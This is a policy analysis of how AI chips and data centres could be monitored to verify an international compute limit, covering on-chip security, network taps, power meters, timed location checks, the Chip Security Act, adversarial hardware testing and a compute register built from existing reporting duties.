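The model assumes that every new chip carries the mechanism from the first day, but manufacturers keep selling old designs after they introduce new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was still selling A100s in the last quarter of 2023, more than a year after the first H100s. A mechanism introduced with a new chip would therefore take longer to reach most sales than the model assumes, unless a rule also covered existing designs. Epoch AI also finds that an older generation of Nvidia chips tends to take about four years from its introduction to fall below half of the company's cumulative compute.

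Some manufacturers may never install the mechanism. If they account for a fifth of new compute, the share of compute that has it will be 67% instead of 84% after two years of growth, and can never exceed 80%. For an agreement between the United States and China, this could matter more than any plausible error in the estimate of service life.

Growth may also slow. At 50% a year, the equipped share after two years would be 61%, even without a limit. The model measures computing power, but inspectors may have to look for individual chips. Epoch AI counts an A100 as just under a third of an H100, so old chips make up a larger share of the devices in use than of the computing power. Covering 84% of computing power could therefore leave well over 16% of the chips unmonitored.

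### Share or amount

Whether 84% is good enough depends on the agreement's rule. An agreement might aim to stop any country from secretly overtaking the leading developers while still letting those developers grow. A country that cheats would then need a substantial fraction of the world's compute to keep up, and the old chips would become less useful every year. In that case, the equipped share is a reasonable guide to how well the mechanism is working.

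The share is a poor guide to risk if a fixed amount of compute is enough to do serious harm. A mechanism that covered 99% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave 150,000 outside it. For comparison, WhiteFiber says that xAI's Colossus data centre opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Chips scattered among many owners would be harder to use together than chips in one building, though perhaps not much harder if Harack and colleagues are right about training across many sites. If dangerous models come to need less compute, the same chips will become more dangerous.

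A halt to advanced training is the hardest case, because the amount of compute that matters is fixed and chip sales may also be flat. After two years, roughly a third of all compute would lack the mechanism. Inspectors would need another way to monitor those chips, such as visits and cameras, for most of the chips' remaining life.

It also matters who owns the old chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most unequipped chips would therefore belong to these five well-known companies, whose large data centres inspectors could visit. This would reassure the American government more than the Chinese one, which would probably regard the five companies as the most likely places for America to cheat. Any government would have trouble locating chips held by other owners.

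Second-hand sales could make that problem worse. IntuitionLabs reports a market in used A100s, H100s and V100s, with a refurbished A100 offered at $7,800 in 2026. Rajgopal describes the market as thin, but it would probably grow if the largest owners began replacing the many chips they have bought since 2023. Cheap used chips would suit a buyer who cannot get new ones legally and can accept high electricity costs.

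Large numbers of new chips already go missing. In a report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Her median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* point to Malaysia as one possible route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

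Inspectors therefore can't remove a chip from the count just because a company's records list it as retired. Unless they know the chip was destroyed, its first owner may have moved it from a large data centre they can visit to a small one they don't know about.

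## Choosing and testing mechanisms for chips and data centres

To check compliance with a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors need tools that show what chips are computing. A July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues divides these tools into security features inside the chip and separate devices that either read the data chips exchange or measure something physical, such as power use. The table also includes location checks, which show only where chips are but are closer to being ready for use.

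| Mechanism | What it observes | What it could establish | Use on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Programs, models and data that the chip loads | Which work the chip did | Only if the chip already has the circuits |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether a group of chips did only the declared work | Possible for simpler versions |
| Power meters and other analog sensors, with re-running of samples | Physical signs of activity, and samples of declared work | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for all the computing | Possible |
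| FlexHEG, a secure processor beside the chip | Data entering and leaving the chip | Whether the work follows agreed rules | Partly possible |
| Location check | How quickly the chip answers a trusted server | Roughly where the chip is | Possible by software on recent chips |

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade both on-chip and off-chip tools until research advances much further. They relied on published work and 18 expert interviews because engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the tools.

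### Security features inside the chip

The simplest feature is secure boot, in which a chip checks at startup that its basic software carries a valid digital signature and does not load software that lacks one. Confidential computing seals off programs and data while the chip is using them, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers.

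For verification, the chip would also have to keep a signed record of its work. It could compute a short code, called a hash, from each program and model it loads. Changing a file even slightly changes its hash, so inspectors could compare the record with the developer's declaration without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually leave less room for error than any other tool.

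Inspectors can rely on a signed record only if they trust the chip that signed it. The United States would therefore have to trust Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust Nvidia's, but finished chips are very hard to inspect. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find a reliable way to compare a scan of a chip with its design, and to develop open-source security circuits that many outsiders have examined. Manufacturers would then have to adopt those circuits in their leading chips. Inspectors also need a way to tell which program and model a chip is running when the developer has tried to disguise them, even if everyone trusts the chip's basic software.

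### Network taps and FlexHEG

Developers train large models on many chips at once. The chips repeatedly pool the adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights, which produces heavy, regular traffic. A network tap copies this traffic for analysis. Even a rough record of its volume and timing may help to distinguish a large training run from chips processing customers' requests. Baker and colleagues describe a more demanding test, which was still an unsolved problem when they wrote. Analysts would use everything the chips sent one another, including programs, to confirm that the chips did the declared work and nothing else.

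The recordings would contain a company's secrets, so analysts would need a small, mutually trusted data centre to examine them. The cables between servers are fairly easy to reach, but a tap on them misses the data that chips in the same server exchange over its internal connections. This may be one reason Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

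A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design of this stronger kind. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and checks the data going in and out against a set of agreed rules. The design is flexible because the parties could change the rules after installation, which partly answers the objection that hardware built now will not fit the limit governments eventually choose. But whoever can update the rules gains power over the chip, especially if the processor can also block work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

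Harack and colleagues base one of their schemes on narrow-purpose devices instead. A device with fewer functions is easier for both sides to examine, though it can check fewer kinds of rule. The enclosure that a FlexHEG needs has to be developed separately, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to design and manufacture.

### Power meters and repeated work

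A power meter can't identify a program, but a chip doing heavy arithmetic draws much more electricity than an idle one. Inspectors could combine meter readings with samples of the declared work to account for everything a data centre computed:

1. The developer declares its training runs and keeps copies of the model from regular points along the way, called checkpoints.
2. Inspectors choose some stretches of training at random. Trusted chips repeat each stretch from its opening checkpoint, using the declared code and data, and inspectors compare the result with the next checkpoint.
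3. Inspectors add up the computing that all the declared work required.
4. They compare that total with the amount of computing that the sensors indicate. If the declared work falls short, the chips may have done something else as well.

Because inspectors choose at random, they need to repeat only a small part of a long run. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the probability that they pick at least one false stretch is about:

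**1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If 5% of the stretches of computation a developer reports are false, inspectors who repeat 60 randomly chosen stretches have a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. That chance falls to 45% if only 1% are false, and inspectors would need about 300 samples to raise it back to 95%. These figures assume that repeating a false stretch always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee. Baker and colleagues call for better tests to recognise code and data that a developer has designed to mislead the check.

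An honest calculation may not give exactly the same result when inspectors rerun it, because computers round numbers and chips working in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors have to allow for these small differences without accepting ones large enough to hide cheating.

Comparing totals is even less exact. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. If real training achieves 40% of that, inspectors would expect a total of about 10^25 operations. A developer that declared 7 × 10^24 would seem to have left out about a third. But an honest developer whose software reached only 27% of the maximum would declare the same amount. Inspectors therefore need to predict how efficiently a workload should run and how much power it should draw, which is another of Baker and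 colleagues' open problems. A meter is much more useful if the rule requires chips to stay off, because inspectors then only have to tell an idle data centre from a busy one.

### What owners can retrofit

Owners can add some monitoring to chips after installation, by updating the software on many of them and by placing taps or sensors around them. But nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so Baker and colleagues warn that a scheme based on security features inside chips may require owners to replace insecure ones. The lead-time argument in its strongest form assumes that a chip sold without monitoring stays unmonitored until it retires, which is true only of functions inside the silicon.

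Location checks are the clearest example. Modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of a location check using this feature on Nvidia's H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found that a software-only version looked feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

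Such an update could reach much of the existing stock. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last six years, chips less than three years old provide about 94% of the compute in use. Most of the Nvidia chips among them are probably H100s or newer. Chips from other manufacturers would need their own versions of the update, and some may lack the necessary features.

External devices can provide information about what a chip is doing, but they require much more access to data centres. If the world's 15 million or so H100-equivalents were all H100s in servers of eight, one device per server would mean nearly 1.9 million devices. Installers would have to enter rooms that hold commercial secrets and interrupt some of the work there. Each device also gives hackers another target and has to work with servers that weren't designed for it.

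Both kinds of retrofit need the owner's cooperation. Someone who is hiding chips will not install an update or allow a technician to fit a sensor. Inspectors could treat it as a warning when a chip fails to respond, but only if they have a list of the chips that should respond.

Retrofitting is most useful for the large, known data centres that hold most of the older chips. A government that expects a limit within a few years could prioritise taps and sensors, but it should still press chip designers to improve the security circuits in their next products.

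### How to locate a chip

In a location check, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so in a round trip of *t* milliseconds the signal can travel at most 100*t* km each way. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

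Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, so only a fast reply rules out many places. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply after 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km from Singapore. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from up to 3,000 km away, far enough to include Guangzhou, or from a congested line in Malaysia. Inspectors can repeat the measurement or use several servers, each of which limits the chip to a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. A cautious inspector would base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which widens the radius of the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km.

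This assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might obtain the secret key that proves its identity. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it is unclear how well the method would work on millions of chips.

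*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed whether methods for locating exported chips were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software were among those that failed the security criterion.

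The same team compared the costs of the two methods that passed. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews team member Jacob Feldgoise, who says they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The result is strong within the model, but real costs could fall outside the range the team assumed. It also concerns smuggling, where a regulator can use the cheaper method to find leads and send inspectors to follow them up. In a treaty between rivals, inspectors may be worth their higher cost because they can see much more than a chip's location.

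CSET calls the cost of a location system feasible but "non-trivial", which sounds higher than IAPS's figure of under $1 million. CSET may have a larger system in mind, because it wants a certified third party to run the servers and inspectors to investigate leads. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. A treaty would probably need stronger security, which may explain why Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for the same basic method.

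Location checks can reveal that someone has moved chips to an undeclared site, but inspectors need taps, sensors or on-chip records to learn how the chips are being used. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia can train a model for a customer anywhere in the world. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that some Chinese companies already rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips. Under a limit on training, a forbidden run could therefore take place entirely on chips that are where their owners declared them.

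### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon try location checks on a large scale. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of that version. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. By the same deadline, the department would have to write a rule requiring companies to tell it when the mechanism could not confirm that a chip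 had stayed out of forbidden destinations, or when they found evidence of tampering.

The bill allows quite different methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists inspections of facilities, assurances from companies and timed location signals. A company's assurance would be hard to reconcile with CSET's demand for verifiable results. CSET recommends flexibility at first, but only among methods that meet all its criteria. If the Commerce Department accepted assurances alone, the law could take full effect without anyone learning much about timed signals.

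Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law at the end of 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. At the current rate of growth, chip sales by then would be about 39 times today's.

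In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

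Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, but other evidence supports his claim that Nvidia can build such a system. The H100 demonstration predates the dispute, and Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. The association may still be right that the methods are untested, since a company can add a feature to its chips long before anyone knows how well it resists a determined smuggler.

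Others fear that the bill would weaken the chips or give Washington control over them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be interpreted to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause limits what the law requires, but would not by itself persuade a foreign buyer that a chip has no such function.

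Congress was still considering the bill on 4 December 2026, and it had support in both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, so the final provisions may differ from the March version. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

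Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), the R Street Institute objects that moving the Chip Security Act through the defence bill inhibits debate about it.

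Even if it passes, the Act will not verify a limit on AI. The March version concerns chips abroad, so other governments would learn nothing from it about the large stock inside the United States, and American officials would keep the results. The Act's main value for a future agreement would be practical experience. Engineers would learn how often chips fail to respond even when their owners are following the rules, and officials would learn how many leads they can investigate.

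### Pilot, attack, then produce

A tool that catches smugglers may fail against a state with its own laboratories and a large budget. Governments should therefore decide what a mechanism must be able to verify before they order it in quantity. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, run through voluntary commitments by companies or with government AI security institutes, followed by independent attempts to break the designs. CSET proposes a testing period for location checks before the Commerce Department makes any one approach compulsory. Early testing matters because a flaw found after a million devices are installed may mean replacing them all instead of redesigning a prototype.

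The pilot should run in a working data centre whose owner has agreed to take part. Testers can stage violations and count how many the mechanism misses. They should also measure how much it slows the chips, how often it breaks down and which secrets it exposes. The acceptable values depend on the rule, and the parties need to set them before they see the results.

When few chips have been diverted, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a system checks a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 100. It flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Inspectors would receive about 1,095 alarms, of which only 95, or about 9%, would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, almost half would be real. Under a treaty, frequent false alarms could do more harm than wasting inspectors' visits, because each false alarm might look like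 evidence that a rival is cheating.

Once the pilot works, an independent team should try to defeat the mechanism. Its members should gain nothing from the mechanism's approval. They should have the complete design and enough devices to take apart, because a state that owns the data centre will have plenty of time alone with the hardware. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Here, that would mean letting everyone study the equipment while keeping secret which pieces of work inspectors will check. If the agreement is between rivals, each side should also send its own team.

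The testers should report weaknesses to the designers first, and a new team should test the repaired version. A device could reasonably pass if a team with an agreed budget and deadline cannot make it give a false result without leaving evidence. A failed attack shows only that this team could not do it with that much money, so the budget should bear some relation to what a hostile state would spend.

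Mass-produced devices may differ from the prototypes that the testers examined, so both sides should be able to pick finished devices at random and compare them with the approved design. If 5% of the devices differ, a sample of 60 will probably include at least one of them, but it could easily miss a few altered devices among thousands. It would help to begin with a small batch and expand only after those devices have worked for some months.

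If a crisis arrives before the tests are complete, governments could install the first batch of devices alongside human inspectors and use the readings to decide where to look more closely. They should not accuse another state of cheating based on a device that nobody has seriously tried to break.

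## Turning existing reporting duties into a register of compute

Location checks, network taps and site visits work better if inspectors have a list of the chips in a country. Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many large data centres, has no such list. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States to name the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

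A compute register is an official record of who holds AI chips and where. Companies already report a good deal about AI models, data centres and chip exports, and governments could use these reports to start the register.

### What a register has to hold

To be useful for checking a limit on AI, a register needs at least these entries:

- the owner of the chips, and the company that operates or rents them if that is someone else
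- the address of the site
- the type of chip and the number of each type
- every transfer, including sales, moves between sites and scrapping
- large training runs, with the amount of computing, the dates and the site

The register needs separate entries for owner and user because, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes, most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use. It should also list chips by model, without converting them into H100-equivalents, so that an inspector counting devices in a hall knows how many to expect. Epoch AI counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could mean 100,000 H100s or about 43,000 TPUv7s.

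A register of compute goes out of date quickly. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the register will omit about 60% of it after a year without updates. Even with quarterly updates, it would omit about a fifth by the time the next reports arrived. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that growth has averaged 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a register left for a year would omit about 70%.

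### What companies report now

The first table shows who must report under the main existing laws. The second shows how far their reports would fill a register.

| Duty | Who must report | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification of large models | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | August 2025 |
| EU data-centre energy reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment | National authorities or a European database | September 2024 |
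| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers above the same compute threshold | Department of Financial Services | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |
| China's filing of generative AI services | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | August 2023 |
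| US export licences and remote-access rule | Exporters of advanced chips and some foreign data centres | Commerce Department | Remote-access rule from November 2026 |

| Duty | Owner of chips | Location of chips | Type and number | Transfers | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU energy reporting | Owner of the site | Yes | Server capacity only | No | No |
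| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Indirectly |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Indirectly |
| Chinese filing | No | No | No | No | No |
| US export controls | Buyer and end user | Destination | Yes, for licensed exports | Some | No |

Most of these duties concern models and the companies that offer them. The EU AI Act is the most useful for recording training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. The developer must also document the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. A run of that size takes 10,000 H100s about a month, but the developer does not have to list the chips or say which building they are in. A company that only rents out its chips does not have to notify the Commission, even if it owns 100,000 of them.

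California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. In California, developers publish information about their models and report dangerous incidents. The largest also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York adds registration, which will at least give officials a list of the largest developers. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of developers, and whoever keeps a register would also need the power to audit them.

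China's filing duty has no compute threshold. Companies file details of their algorithms and an assessment of their services' security. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a secret training run would require no filing.

The EU's energy scheme comes closest to a register of sites. Operators report each site's owner, location, power demand and energy use every year. The 500 kW threshold is low enough to include quite small AI installations. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW at most, so 500 kW can power roughly 400 chips. But operators do not have to count AI chips separately, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

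### The remote-access rule

American export controls produce the most detailed records of hardware. An exporter applying for a licence must name the buyer, the end user, the item and the quantity. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips already needed licences to ship to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

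Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

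A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings.

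Parts of the rule could supply entries for a register:

- Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.
- A data centre that later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out this provision, which gives officials some information about chips long after their sale.
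- Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Their applications should give the department a first list of existing arrangements.
- Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They can ship to American-owned recipients there without one, but then have to file monthly reports, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says are due by the first business day of the following month.

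Export licensing records would leave large gaps in a register of compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where selling a chip requires no export licence. American officials could therefore know more about 1,000 chips in Thailand than about 100,000 in Texas. Many sales to allied countries also need no licence, and the licensing system doesn't cover chips that China designs and makes for itself.

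### Who may see the records

For a treaty, governments also need permission to share their records with one another. Among the laws in the tables, the EU AI Act gives this permission most clearly. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have agreed on how to protect it.

Under the other laws, information mostly stays within the jurisdiction that collects it. Californian officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The EU publishes its energy data only in aggregate and keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential. Chinese officials must protect the commercial secrets they see, and the filing rules make no provision for foreign inspectors. Under American export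 law, licence information stays confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Malaysia wants its list to help enforce American rules, but it will probably still need the Secretary's approval, which a rival of the United States would be much less likely to get.

### The American duty that lasted 15 months

The United States briefly had something closer to a compute register. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, so the cluster requirement covered only the largest sites.

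In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly and include their plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If AI compute has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, more than four-fifths of today's total was added after the duty ended. A later president could restore the duty quickly, but officials would have to reconstruct the missing period from companies' files.

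Other American rules on AI chips have changed almost as fast. In January 2025 the department published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the department's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review.

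The remote-access rule may also be fragile. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise companies that its export regulations didn't cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both the advice and the support for the bill.

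A statute would protect the reporting duty better than an executive order does, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The duty is also safer if other officials want the data. European energy planners need to know how much electricity data centres use, whatever happens to AI policy, and customs officers need import records to collect tariffs. A register built on energy or customs reporting might therefore survive a change of government that would end one justified only by the dangers of AI.

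### Testing declarations from outside

A government that plans to cheat will leave chips out of its register, so its rivals need figures from elsewhere. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a chip-import explorer, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have gone. Epoch AI estimates that China accounts for about 10% of the compute added since 2022, including chips made in China. If China declared only 5%, other governments would have good reason to ask about the difference.

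Customs records have well-known weaknesses. They cover only goods that cross a border, as the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) explains, so a chip made and used in the same country never appears. A chip can cross several borders, first on its own, then on a circuit board and finally inside a server, and careless analysts will count it more than once. The categories are also broad, and World Trade Atlas (2026) warns that the trade codes it uses cannot separate AI chips from other chips, computers and parts.

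Analysts can compare customs figures with evidence about production. Every advanced AI chip uses part of a silicon wafer, some high-bandwidth memory and space on a packaging line. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts estimates of chip production into amounts of these inputs and compares them with the global supply. A country that bought enough memory for two million chips but declared only one million would need to explain the difference.

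Large data centres provide a different kind of evidence. To estimate Amazon's production of its own Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres that together hold about 1.3 million of them. It assumes that this is perhaps half of the total, which gives 2.6 million. A modest error in that assumption would change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips. The total would be 3.25 million if the two sites held 40% of the chips, and about 2.2 million if they held 60%.

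Electricity records are useful for checking individual sites. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because of cooling and other equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them should draw about 140 megawatts. If the operator declares 100,000 H100s and the grid company supplies 200 megawatts, inspectors should visit. A match would be less informative, because the site could be running newer chips that do more work for the same power.

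Outsiders know less about China's computing infrastructure than about that of the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information is generally opaque. An American declaration would therefore be easier to test from public sources than a Chinese one, which gives the United States a reason to ask for more inspections in return.

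### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a country makes AI chips, imports none, and has signed an agreement that requires a register. Inspectors subtract the number of chips with known destinations from the number made. The figures below are invented, and the errors are standard deviations.

| Entry | Chips | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 5,000,000 | 2%, or 100,000 |
| Exported | 1,500,000 | 3%, or 45,000 |
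| Retired and destroyed | 200,000 | 20%, or 40,000 |
| Declared in the register | 3,150,000 | 1%, or 31,500 |
| Unexplained remainder | 150,000 | about 121,000 |

The remainder is 5,000,000 − 1,500,000 − 200,000 − 3,150,000 = 150,000 chips. If the four errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 121,000. The 95% range extends roughly twice that on either side, so the number of missing chips could be anything from zero, if the country is honest, to about 387,000, which is more than three times as many as xAI's Colossus had when it opened.

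The production figure causes most of the uncertainty. If inspectors could reduce its error from 2% to 0.5% by reading the factories' records, the combined error would fall to about 72,000 chips. The estimate of missing chips would then range from about 8,000 to 292,000, so inspectors could be fairly confident that some were missing. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government that wants a reliable register should probably start with them. American rules already require chip factories and packaging companies to investigate some of their customers, and officials could build on these rules.

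Even a small percentage error is a large number of chips because the world stock is so large. An error of 3% in a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents is 450,000, roughly as many chips as smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate that Tavenner cites. Today's outside estimates can be off by a factor of about 1.5, so checking declarations against them could reveal that a state had declared only a third of its chips, but not that it had hidden 5%.

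Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants, where they call the remainder "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because manufacturers can number them.

A cheat would also put false entries where the records already contain large errors. In the example, a false claim to have destroyed 50,000 chips would be hard to distinguish from poor record-keeping, so inspectors would have to witness the destruction or examine the remains.

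### How to upgrade a reporting duty

A legislature could turn an existing duty into part of a register in these steps:

1. Introduce common identifiers. Each company, site and chip needs one number that officials use in every system. At present, a European official has no easy way to connect a model notified under the AI Act with the data centre that trained it.
2. Add chip-level fields. Operators would report the model and serial number of each chip and the date they installed it. A threshold of about 750 H100s would match the remote-access rule and include far smaller sites than the 2023 order did.
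3. Record transfers. Seller and buyer would each report every sale, so that a missing or false report shows up as a mismatch. Owners would also report moves and scrapping.
4. Create audit rights. Auditors need to enter data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and see electricity bills. They also need access to sites that are not on the register. Audits of AI developers, as in Illinois, would have to extend to companies that only own chips.
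5. Provide a legal route for sharing. The law should say which foreign or international bodies may see which fields, and for what purpose, so that companies know the limits on any reuse of their data.

With serial numbers, an unexplained remainder of 150,000 chips in the reconciliation would become a list of particular chips, each with a last known holder whom inspectors could question. Inspectors would still need production and component data to look for factories that had never reported.

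Legislators should settle the fifth step first, even though officials would use it last. Companies that handed over records under a promise of secrecy will object, perhaps successfully, if a government later wants to show those records to a rival government. A clause that allows sharing only if a treaty enters into force would avoid this problem and need not reveal anything before then.

The EU could start by adding chip counts to its energy reports, which already cover data centres' owners and locations. The United States has the harder task, because most of the world's AI chips are there and it no longer has any general duty to report them. Malaysia may move sooner. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If these disclosures and exporters' monthly reports to Washington both included serial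 numbers, the two governments could compare them to find chips that left the United States for Malaysia but never arrived.

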